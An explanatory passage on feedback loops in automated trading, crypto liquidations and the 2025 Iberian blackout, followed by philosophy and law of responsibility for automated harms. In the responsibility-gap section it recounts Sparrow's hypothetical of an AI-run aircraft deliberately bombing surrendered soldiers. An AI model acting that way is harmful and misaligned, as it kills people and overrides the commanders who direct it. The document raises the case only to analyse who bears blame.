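Researchers disagree about whether fast trading has raised g in ordinary markets. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) studied futures on the S&P 500 share index with a model in which each price change comes from either outside news or an earlier price change. In this model, g is the share of price changes that come from earlier ones, which they estimated at about 30% in 1998 and more than 70% from 2007. But *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) reports that Hardiman and Bouchaud, using a different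 estimator, found that g stayed stable and close to 1 for about ten years. If they are right, the market was always very reactive and fast trading did not make it more so.

Both estimates are based on counts of price changes, most of them tiny, so neither can predict the size of a crash. They may also be too high. When Garcia Seuma applied a related method to forced sales on a cryptocurrency exchange on a calm day, it gave about 0.57, while direct measurement gave 0.03. He attributes the higher figure to such sales clustering even when one does not cause the next.

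### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate futures and shares. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the report's summary.

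On the day of the Flash Crash, worries about European debt had already pushed prices down. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, a type of S&P 500 future, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies this loop as the source of the crash.

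Under the 9% rule, each round of selling in such a loop can be larger than the last. If each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading in the following minute, counting the sale itself, the program then sells another 0.09m contracts. So g is 0.09m, which is 0.45 if m is five but more than 1 if m is twelve. In the 15 seconds or so after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, so they were passing many of the same contracts back and forth. The program sold its 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. The same fund company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, using both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

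By 2:45:28 the E-Mini had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and the buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. The timing and the continued selling are consistent with the pause having caused the recovery, but one episode is not enough to prove that it did.

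A separate crisis in individual shares began at about the same time. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had programmed their systems to pause if prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data for errors. Pausing was sensible for any one firm, but so many paused or withdrew together that some shares had almost no buyers, while customers' automatic orders to sell kept arriving. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. Unlike the five-second pause in Chicago, which had stopped both buyers and sellers, the firms' own pauses mostly removed buyers.

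The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), defended the fund by pointing out that its 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. These percentages understate the sale's effect, because so much of the volume was high-frequency traders trading with one another. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the program sold about 35,000 contracts. Over the same period, all the investors who weren't trading for quick resale sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought, so the program's sales alone exceeded the whole imbalance. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, nevertheless found "no one culprit" in the statement *Crash Cart*. The program could have had a large effect without being the only cause, because it needed the other traders' volume to sell so quickly.

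### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at the American broker Knight Capital traded by mistake for about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The program kept sending orders because it did not register that they had already been filled. Unlike the flash crash, this failure did not depend on a cascade of responses from other firms' programs.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how one of Knight's servers turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. A technician installing new code on eight servers missed one. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. The function had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when a customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counter in 2005 without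 retesting the function, so when the 212 orders reached the server, the function kept trading after they were complete.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, managers saw a huge position building but could not quickly tell where it came from. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

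The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could block orders. The firm built up positions of about $6.65 billion, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. An automatic block at the limit would have taken effect within about a second, before anyone could have read an email. An SEC rule already required brokers to have automatic limits of this kind.

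### Forced sales of cryptocurrency, October 2025

When cryptocurrency exchanges lend to traders, their rules create a feedback loop. Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to bet $10,000 on a rising price. A 10% fall would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange automatically sells to close the position after a 9% fall. That sale can push the price low enough that the exchange must close another trader's position. If the price falls 12% before the sale goes through, the trader has lost $1,200 and somebody else must cover the missing $200. The exchange first uses its insurance fund. If that is not enough, it closes other traders' profitable positions and uses part of their profits, which is called auto-deleveraging.

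On 10 October 2025, after a threat of a 100% tariff on China, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of such bets in about a day, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025). Chitra reports that one exchange, Hyperliquid, used auto-deleveraging to close $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the main burst between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC.

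From the best measurement of the crash, Garcia Seuma concludes that a sudden outside shock pushed many traders past their limits at once and that the loop contributed only modestly, even though the crash looks like a chain reaction. Hyperliquid publishes its trades, including which ones it forced, so Garcia Seuma could estimate g during the crash. It peaked at about 0.2, which would turn a 10% shock into a fall of 12.5%. About 88% of the forced selling after the crash began came in the first 30 minutes.

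Hyperliquid's safeguards helped keep g low. A backstop took over 63% of the forced sales, so they never reached the open market. In the worst minute, it absorbed $576 million out of $641 million. Garcia Seuma predicts that an exchange without such a backstop would have a higher g.

There are two reasons for caution about the low figure. One estimate treats all $644 million of forced sales in the first half hour, out of $733 million overall, as the initial shock, even if some of them came from a chain reaction. Other estimates that do not make this assumption also came out below 1. More importantly, the measurements cover only one exchange, Hyperliquid. A fall in prices there can lower prices on other exchanges and set off forced sales, which can then lower prices on Hyperliquid. Nobody has measured g for that larger loop.

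The safeguards also moved the losses to other people. Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid took between $45 million and $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed to cover the shortfall. A trader who held a winning position as insurance against losses elsewhere could lose that insurance just when it was needed. Wright, who works for LMAX Group, a company in the industry, argues in *October’s crash shows crypto has come of age* that the market broadly passed the test because no wider breakdown followed. FTI Consulting, however, describes the crash as the start of a sell-off that lasted into December.

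### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

Power stations disconnect automatically when the grid's voltage is too high, because high voltage can damage their equipment. In Spain, these disconnections spread a disturbance that blacked out all of mainland Spain and Portugal.

The official findings come from a panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Many generators help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating current without doing useful work. When a generator disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises and may reach the level at which the next generator disconnects. The loss of generation can also reduce the load on some transmission lines, which raises the voltage further.

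ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the timing.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

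The three losses totaled about 2,000 MW in 20 seconds, roughly 8% of the 25,638 MW Spain was using, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Each loss was larger than the one before, as in a loop with g above 1.

The settings left little room for error. Spain allowed its main high-voltage grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, but Meyer-Tien notes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators could disconnect at 435 or 440. Many generators also had protection settings that violated the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Disconnecting early could protect a plant while making conditions worse for everyone else on the grid.

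The grid's last line of defence, also automatic, cut off customers as the frequency fell. That is the right response to a shortage of power, but it lightens the load on the lines and tends to raise the voltage, so it could not stop this kind of collapse. Fully restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance apart from a brief one in a small area of France. Disconnecting the lines at the border probably helped limit the spread. An automatic disconnection can therefore contain a disturbance or spread it, depending on what the disconnected part was doing for the rest of the grid.

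### Halts, limits, kill switches and staggered settings

Most of the remedies are sense-and-respond systems too, with their own false alarms and misses.

| Remedy | Trigger | Response | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | Price moves too far or too fast | Stops everyone trading in that market | Linked markets keep falling |
| Order limit | An order or position exceeds a set size | Blocks further orders | Blocks a purchase that would have steadied the price |
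| Kill switch | A person's command, or a set loss | Disconnects one firm or program | Removes a buyer when buyers are scarce |
| Staggered settings | A different threshold for each machine | Machines drop out one by one | The thresholds are too close together |

A halt interrupts the loop for everyone and gives people time to check their data. After the flash crash, American regulators approved a five-minute pause for any major share that moved 10% within five minutes. They needed a new trigger because no existing market-wide halt had gone off on 6 May. The Chicago exchange's current version pauses a contract for 2 to 10 seconds and cancels the orders that caused the sudden move, according to the trading company Topstep. FTI Consulting notes that cryptocurrency markets have no equivalent automatic halts.

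Order limits and kill switches suit a case like Knight's, where one program is at fault and the market is better off without it. They are less reliable in a cascade. If 20 firms set their programs to shut down after the same loss, the shutdowns can remove 20 buyers at once, much as firms' pauses removed buyers in 2010. A kill switch that a person must press also depends on someone recognising the fault in time, and Knight's staff had no written guidance on when to disconnect.

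Staggered settings are meant to prevent generators from all reacting together. Suppose ten generators each raise the voltage by 1 kilovolt when they disconnect. If all ten are set to disconnect at 440 kilovolts, a brief rise to that level disconnects them all and adds 10 kilovolts. If their settings are instead 2 kilovolts apart, starting at 440, the first disconnection raises the voltage to 441, which is below the next setting, and the cascade stops. In effect, g is the rise from each disconnection divided by the gap between settings, here one half. If each disconnection added 3 kilovolts, all ten would still disconnect. Wider gaps would prevent that too, but only if some of the equipment could survive higher voltages.

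Somebody also has to assign the settings. A grid operator or regulator can do this for power stations, and an exchange can impose a halt on all its traders. Nobody had that role for the two booksellers, or for the many exchanges that trade the same cryptocurrencies.

### Whether automation steadies things in ordinary times

Automatic systems can also make g negative by counteracting a change. If a 1% fall leads programs to buy enough to raise the price by half as much, g is −0.5 and the formula gives a final fall of 0.67%. A thermostat counteracts changes in a room's temperature in the same way. A response that is too strong or too late overshoots, as the governor on Airy's telescope did.

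Some of the evidence from 6 May 2010 shows automation steadying the market. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries absorbed the first of the fund's sales, and firms that trade on price differences between markets spread the pressure more widely. Even in the worst 20 minutes, more than 98% of shares changed hands within 10% of their earlier price. In its case against Knight, the SEC accepted that automated trading speeds up investors' trades and lowers some of their costs.

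How much of today's trading is automated depends on the definition, because software handles nearly every order but chooses only some of them. Filimonov and Sornette put high-frequency trading alone at over 60% in 2009. Markets can stay calm for long periods with that much automated trading, but this is weak evidence that automation causes the calm, because there is no similar market without it for comparison.

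Calm periods are also a poor guide to a crisis, because the same automatic system can stabilize a market or a power grid up to a threshold and destabilize it beyond that. The high-frequency traders typically held no more than three or four thousand E-Mini contracts combined. They bought about 3,300 while the fund was selling, and then began to sell. Some Spanish generators helped hold the voltage down until it reached their disconnection settings, then disconnected, which pushed it up. An engineer who studied either system on a normal day would have recorded a stabilizing response and a negative g.

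The Spanish grid also had too little automatic voltage control. Many wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not adjust reactive power when the voltage changed. Staff had to manually connect shunt reactors, the large coils that bring voltage down. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and staff had no time to connect the rest. ENTSO-E's panel therefore recommends that generators respond to voltage automatically and have better settings for when they disconnect.

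## Who answers for an automatic response

Investigators of the Iberian blackout could list, second by second, which groups of power stations disconnected. A list like that identifies causes, but someone still has to work out who was at fault, who owes an explanation and who pays. These can be different people even when only one system fails.

### Cause, blame, explanation and payment

Suppose a city bus with automatic emergency braking is travelling at 30 mph on a clear road. Its software classifies the shadow of a bridge as a stationary lorry and brakes hard. A standing passenger falls and breaks her wrist. The driver is paying attention, but the bus has nearly stopped before he can react.

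Several people helped cause the fall. An engineer at the brake manufacturer set a sensitive threshold so that the brakes would rarely miss a real obstacle. The bus company chose the system and the route, and the driver started the bus that morning. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, call this causal responsibility, and a person can have it without doing anything wrong. Their example is a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and drops a tube of poison.

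Blame requires more than that. Suppose drivers had reported eleven false stops under the same bridge, and the depot manager, whose job was to send such reports to the manufacturer, never sent them. He is to blame, although he was nowhere near the bus and the engineer did more to cause the stop. Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish moral responsibility, which makes someone a fair target for blame or praise, from role responsibility, which consists of the duties of a job. The manager is to blame because he neglected the duties of his job.

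The passenger will also want to know why the bus stopped. The manager cannot tell her, because he does not know how the software interprets shadows. The bus company owes her an explanation but will have to get it from the manufacturer. Her compensation may come from an insurer that had no part in the incident.

If nobody had reported a false stop before, there might be no one to blame for the woman's broken wrist. She could still reasonably demand an explanation, and she would still have a claim for her costs.

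### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is to blame. Normally, a manual specifies what a device will do, and so passes control of it from the maker to the user. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is responsible because candles do not normally explode. But nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own behaviour after the sale.

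One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the system had adjusted its own settings since installation. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so Matthias does not count them as product flaws.

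The argument runs as follows.

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if that person had control over what caused it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody controlled or could foresee this particular act of a learning machine.
3. So nobody is to blame for it.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. He imagines an aircraft run by sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He argues that the programmers are not to blame if they warned the army of the risk, or if the machine has learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control. The commander is not to blame for a choice his order did not determine. Blaming the machine makes no sense, in Sparrow's view, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.

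Sparrow also argues that armies owe it to their enemies to ensure that somebody can be held responsible for each death, and that the relatives are entitled to know who that is and why the death happened. He therefore concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. An army could declare the commander responsible, but then it might punish him for something he could not control.

### Whether the argument covers fixed rules

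Matthias did not apply his argument to conventional programs. A programmer who writes every step can inspect and correct it, so the errors are the programmer's own. Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner likewise hold that blame for a deterministic system lies with whoever built or operated it (*Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, 2020). Sparrow compares weapons of limited autonomy to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts the risk that the shell will miss its target.

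This is mostly right, but fixed rules can also prevent control and foresight. The two booksellers whose programs drove up the price of a book about flies each used a simple rule, but neither could have predicted the result from its own rule. Learning does not always remove control either, since a manufacturer that freezes a learned detector before selling it can test it for as long as it likes. The second premise requires a harm that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. Learning makes such harms more likely, but they can occur without it.

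Landmines are an awkward case for Sparrow. They have almost no autonomy, yet he objects to anti-personnel mines partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. An army that mines a field is clearly to blame when a farmer steps on a mine, and its failure to consider that farmer in particular is part of what it did wrong.

The argument's weakest point is its demand that someone foresee the particular act. Suppose the bus company runs 50 buses for 40,000 miles a year each, and the brakes make one hard false stop per 100,000 miles. That is 20 false stops a year, and if one in ten injures somebody, the company should expect two injuries. It cannot predict which shadow or which passenger, but the chance of at least one injury in a year is

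1 − e^(−2) ≈ 86%

Matthias rejected this reply because a statistic about lifts in general does not guarantee that a given lift will work. But people often assign blame based on such general knowledge. A landlord who never repairs a rotten staircase is to blame when somebody falls, even though he did not know who would fall or when.

### Blame for taking the risk

Lauwaert and Oimann make a similar reply with the case of a driver with epilepsy. He knows he might have a seizure, drives anyway, loses control and injures a cyclist. He had no control at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he knowingly took the risk. They say the same of a commander who launches an autonomous weapon. Their argument is a form of the tracing that philosophers of human control rely on.

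Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, adds that someone who chooses to use a dangerous device run by a randomising program is responsible for what it does, so unpredictability alone does not remove responsibility. In his view, a responsibility gap could arise only if the machine acted independently, but cars and military robots mostly act in collaboration with people who start and supervise them.

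These replies refute the claim that blame requires control at the moment of harm, but they do not show that somebody is always to blame. The driver with epilepsy should have taken the train, but the bus company may have been right to install the brakes if they prevent forty injuries a year and cause two, and if it took reasonable steps to prevent false stops. In that case, the company could have foreseen a broken wrist without having done anything wrong. Lauwaert and Oimann also accept that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

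Less convincingly, they name the occupant of a self-driving car as the most obvious person to blame when it hits a cyclist. The occupant knows that such cars sometimes crash, but the maker knows far more about when and why, and only the maker can change the software.

Accidents that were nobody's fault also happened before there were learning machines. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. Such an accident leaves a responsibility gap only if it seems that somebody should answer for it, and people disagree about how much weight to give that feeling. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, see this as an old dispute about how resentment and similar reactions relate to responsibility.

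### Duties that nobody was given

Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap arises depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, however complex the technology becomes. On this view, the bus company created the gap if it gave nobody the job of reviewing false stops. Kacianka and colleagues add that whoever is supposed to demand an explanation must know that this is their role. If the company and the regulator each assume that the other reviews false stops, nobody will ask the manufacturer to explain them.

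Companies choose how much responsibility to accept. Nyholm contrasts two crashes from 2016. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, Google said it bore some responsibility. When a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the car, Tesla said the customer was always in control and responsible. Both companies promised to improve their equipment.

Armies already have a system for assigning duties, and Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that responsibility for autonomous weapons can be shared along the chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high enough standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. A general can take on a duty to explain and make amends this way. It is harder to see how agreeing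 in advance could make her deserve blame for an act she had no part in, though it would give her a strong reason to ask questions before the machines are launched.

Assigning duties beforehand also helps when many people are at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she ignored them. People were to blame, but it was hard to work out how much blame each deserved. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

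### Gaps that may be worth having

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, as when two patients need the last ventilator. A doctor can deny that anything was lost, make the choice and live with it, or pass it to a colleague, who then has to live with it. Danaher thinks passing the choice to a machine burdens people less, but only if they accept that nobody will carry the blame.

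This is attractive where there is no right answer and the people affected had a say in the rule. It does not excuse the bus's braking for a shadow, because that is an error. The hospital also still chose the rule the machine follows. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, Danaher is concerned with moral responsibility more than legal liability. A family could give up having someone to blame and still insist on an explanation, or on compensation if the machine malfunctioned.

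### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed more than they deserve when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the human nearest to the system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The bus driver would be a clear example if his company disciplined him for failing to override the brakes.

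Responsibility can be harder to assign in real cases. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Uber had disabled the car's built-in collision avoidance because it interfered with Uber's own software, and relied on a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. Kacianka and colleagues describe Vasquez as occupied with monitoring the system, which is what she first told investigators, but federal investigators later concluded that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that monitoring an automated car produces.

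Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. An attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, so she deserved some blame. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, and she was the only one to face a criminal charge.

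Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, offers tests for spotting such arrangements before anything goes wrong. He calls a system "quasi-automated" if the person in it only rubber-stamps what the machine decides. The signs are:

- the person has little time for the task;
- the person lacks the qualifications for it;
- the person carries heavy legal liability if it goes wrong;
- the employer gives little support for demanding or distressing work;
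- the person has to adapt to the system, when it should suit the person;
- the person cannot see all the relevant information;
- the person lacks the authority to change the result, or almost never does so.

The least obvious test concerns liability. A company that gives someone a lot of liability and very little power may be employing that person mainly to take the blame. Wagner's examples include police officers who search air passengers on an algorithm's suggestion. An officer who cannot in practice ignore the suggestion is still personally liable for the search. Another example is the driver of a partly self-driving car, who needs around 10 seconds to take back basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control.

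Wagner wants the safeguards for fully automated decisions to cover quasi-automated ones too, and people's liability to match their power. He points to European aviation, where a 2014 regulation protects front-line staff from punishment for errors in keeping with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations. This protection is meant to encourage them to report mistakes.

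His last test could mislead, because a reviewer might rarely disagree with a system that is rarely wrong. An employer could plant errors to see whether the reviewer catches them, as airports do with their X-ray screeners.

### Measuring a person's share of an outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to put a number on how much a person contributes. They ask how uncertain the outcome remains once the machine's output is known. Where a person makes the final choice X after seeing the machine's classification Y, the person's share is

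Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain choice has 0. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about the choice that remains after learning Y. The share ranges from 0, when the machine's output fully determines the choice, to 1, when the output has no bearing on it.

Suppose software recommends a higher insulin dose for half of a ward's patients and no change for the rest, and the nurse follows each kind of recommendation 90% of the time. She then raises the dose for half of the patients overall, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is

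H(X|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

and her share is 47%. If she followed the software 99% of the time, her share would be 8%.

These percentages measure how much influence a person had, but not whether that influence was good. A nurse who overrides the software in the tenth of cases where it is wrong has the same share as one who overrides it in a random tenth. A nurse who checks every dose and finds them all correct has a share of 0, as does one who approves them unread. The measure also averages over many cases and assumes that the person and the machine behave consistently. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, have since added measures for a single past event, which an accident inquiry needs.

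Douer and Meyer describe an older measure for single events. It gives each contributor a share of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's act made the difference. Suppose two technicians each made a mistake that would have set off the bus's brakes on its own. Neither mistake made the difference, because the brakes would still have come on without it. If one technician had not made a mistake, the other's mistake would have made the difference, so N is 1 and each has a share of one half.

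Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested their formula on 60 students who played quality inspectors, judging from the height of a rectangle on a screen whether a product was defective. A red or green light showed the verdict of a classification system, which was right 87% of the time in its good version and 69% in its weak one. Half of the students saw rectangles that were easier to tell apart. The researchers predicted each group's share of responsibility by assuming that the students would make the best possible use of the light, then calculated it from what the students did.

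| Student's own ability | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |

The prediction failed badly only for weak students with the good system. They overrated their own ability and overruled the light too often. They would have done better by always following it. A larger human share can therefore make the results worse.

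In a second experiment, 30 weak students used two versions of the good system. One was set to weigh the two kinds of error as the students did, and their share was 43%. The other caught nearly every defect but also gave a red light for 65% of sound products, and their share rose to 85%. People rely more on themselves when a machine's designers had different priorities from their own.

The students also rated how much they had contributed. Across the six groups in the two experiments, the average ratings correlated strongly with the measured shares (0.94), though there were only six averages. The ratings depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on what they had contributed. Weak students with the good system felt least responsible. The students were playing for points, and nobody could get hurt. But if the same is true at work, people who supervise a machine that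 performs better than they do may feel little responsibility for its results, while their employer and the courts hold them fully responsible.

### Who pays for a defective product

The law can make someone pay without finding anyone to blame. Product liability in the European Union works this way. A revised directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers products sold before then. The rules for the bus therefore depend on when the manufacturer sold it, even if the accident happens in 2030.

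Under the new directive, software, including AI, counts as a product. The injured passenger can sue the maker of the bus or of the braking system. She must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise later from software under its control, such as an update.

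Matthias's lift manufacturer therefore could not avoid liability just by saying that the system had changed itself. But the directive covers only injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so the executive could not claim for a missed meeting.

People who cannot examine a piece of software will find it hard to prove that it is defective. If the passenger makes a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume a defect. It must also presume one if the passenger shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by arguing that even well-designed automatic brakes sometimes activate unnecessarily.

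Foresight still matters in one defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Member states may restrict this defence. The test is demanding because it is not enough that one firm's engineers were unaware of the defect.

### Who pays when a vehicle drives itself

A 2018 law in Great Britain requires a self-driving vehicle's insurer to compensate people injured in an accident the vehicle causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault, but the injured do not have to wait for that dispute to end.

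The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to answer to the regulator for how each authorised self-driving vehicle drives. A vehicle counts as self-driving only once it is authorised, and it must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The regulator can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information it should disclose.

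The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, but is still responsible for things such as insurance. If the vehicle signals that person to take over, the immunity ends after a warning period, which must be long enough for them to prepare. Wagner's figures suggest ten seconds would often be too short. The Act removes much of the driver's role as a crumple zone, provided regulators set a generous warning period. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

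None of this covers the bus, because a bus with a human driver and automatic brakes does not drive itself. A British passenger would have to bring an ordinary claim against the bus company or the manufacturer, and could find it harder to get compensation than someone injured in a driverless taxi.

### Commanders and weapons

International criminal law holds commanders responsible for some crimes they did not order. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is guilty if forces under his effective control commit crimes because he failed to control them properly, and if he knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take all reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

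This doctrine of command responsibility does not fit Sparrow's aircraft well, because it requires a crime by a subordinate and a machine cannot commit one. It still applies where a subordinate uses the weapon criminally and the commander ignores it. A commander who launches a weapon that he knows will hit civilians can also be directly guilty. But the court normally requires intent, and knowledge that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who only took a serious risk might escape conviction there, although Lauwaert and Oimann would hold him morally responsible.

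States can pay even when no individual is guilty. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the *Vincennes* shot down their airliner, without accepting legal liability. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states be liable for serious violations by autonomous weapons whether or not anyone committed a crime. This would compensate victims, but it would not ensure that a person is held responsible, which Sparrow thinks each victim is owed.

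### What the records must show

Blame, explanation and compensation all depend on evidence of what happened. Kacianka and colleagues suggest using a causal model to decide what to record. Such a model lists the relevant facts and specifies how each depends on the others. For the bus, a simple version is that the brakes engage if

S ≥ T

where S is the software's score for an obstacle and T is the threshold. S depends on what is in front of the camera, how clean the lens is and which version of the software is running.

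A log that shows only that the bus braked is consistent with every explanation. If it also records S and T, investigators can see whether somebody at the depot had changed the threshold. The camera image would show whether the lens was dirty, and the manufacturer could run that image through the same software again if the log recorded the version. The times of the warning and the driver's movements would show whether he had any chance to intervene. For a general AI model, the log should also record the instructions, the stored notes and the available actions, because the model may respond differently to the same image on another day.

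None of those sensor readings would reveal the depot manager's role, so the company has to keep the drivers' reports and a record of who received them, who approved the threshold and who put the system on that route.

Existing legal duties cover only part of this. New cars in the EU must have an event data recorder, which saves speed and braking data from the last few seconds before a crash. Saving is triggered by a jolt like a collision, so a hard stop that throws a passenger to the floor may not be recorded. International rules for automated lane-keeping require a separate record of when the system was on, when it asked the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. That record can show whether the human or the machine was driving, but not why the machine braked. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and their users to keep the logs for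 at least six months. These requirements follow the same postponed timetable as the Act's rules on oversight.

The product liability directive gives manufacturers mixed incentives for record-keeping. If a firm refuses to hand over its records, courts presume that its product was defective, but a firm can only hand over records it has. Courts also presume a defect if another law requires the product to keep a log and it cannot. Where no law requires a log, a firm might judge it safer to record little, although it would then struggle to rebut the other presumptions.

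A loitering munition destroys its own memory when it strikes, so the army has to receive the sensor data beforehand, and jamming may prevent that. If it does, the most reliable record is the crew's pre-launch record of the target profile, the area, the time limit and the name of the officer who approved them.

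## What control is left to the people acted on

People affected by a sense-and-respond system differ in how much say they have over it. A woman with diabetes may choose an automatic insulin pump, set its target and wear it, so she is both its operator and the person it affects. Others accept a system that somebody else runs for other purposes, as borrowers do when a lender fits a device that can stop their car from starting. A farmer who steps on a mine had no part in choosing or running it. A passenger who falls when a bus brakes automatically may later learn the reason from a log, but also had no say in whether the bus should have automatic brakes.

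Everyone these systems act on can gain or lose personal autonomy. Dainow (2017), in *Threats to Autonomy from Emerging ICTs*, argues that surroundings that adjust themselves to a person extend her autonomy if she controls the adjustment and reduce it if she doesn't. This is a good first test, but many people with automatic pumps feel freer after giving up some control.

### Insulin without constant attention

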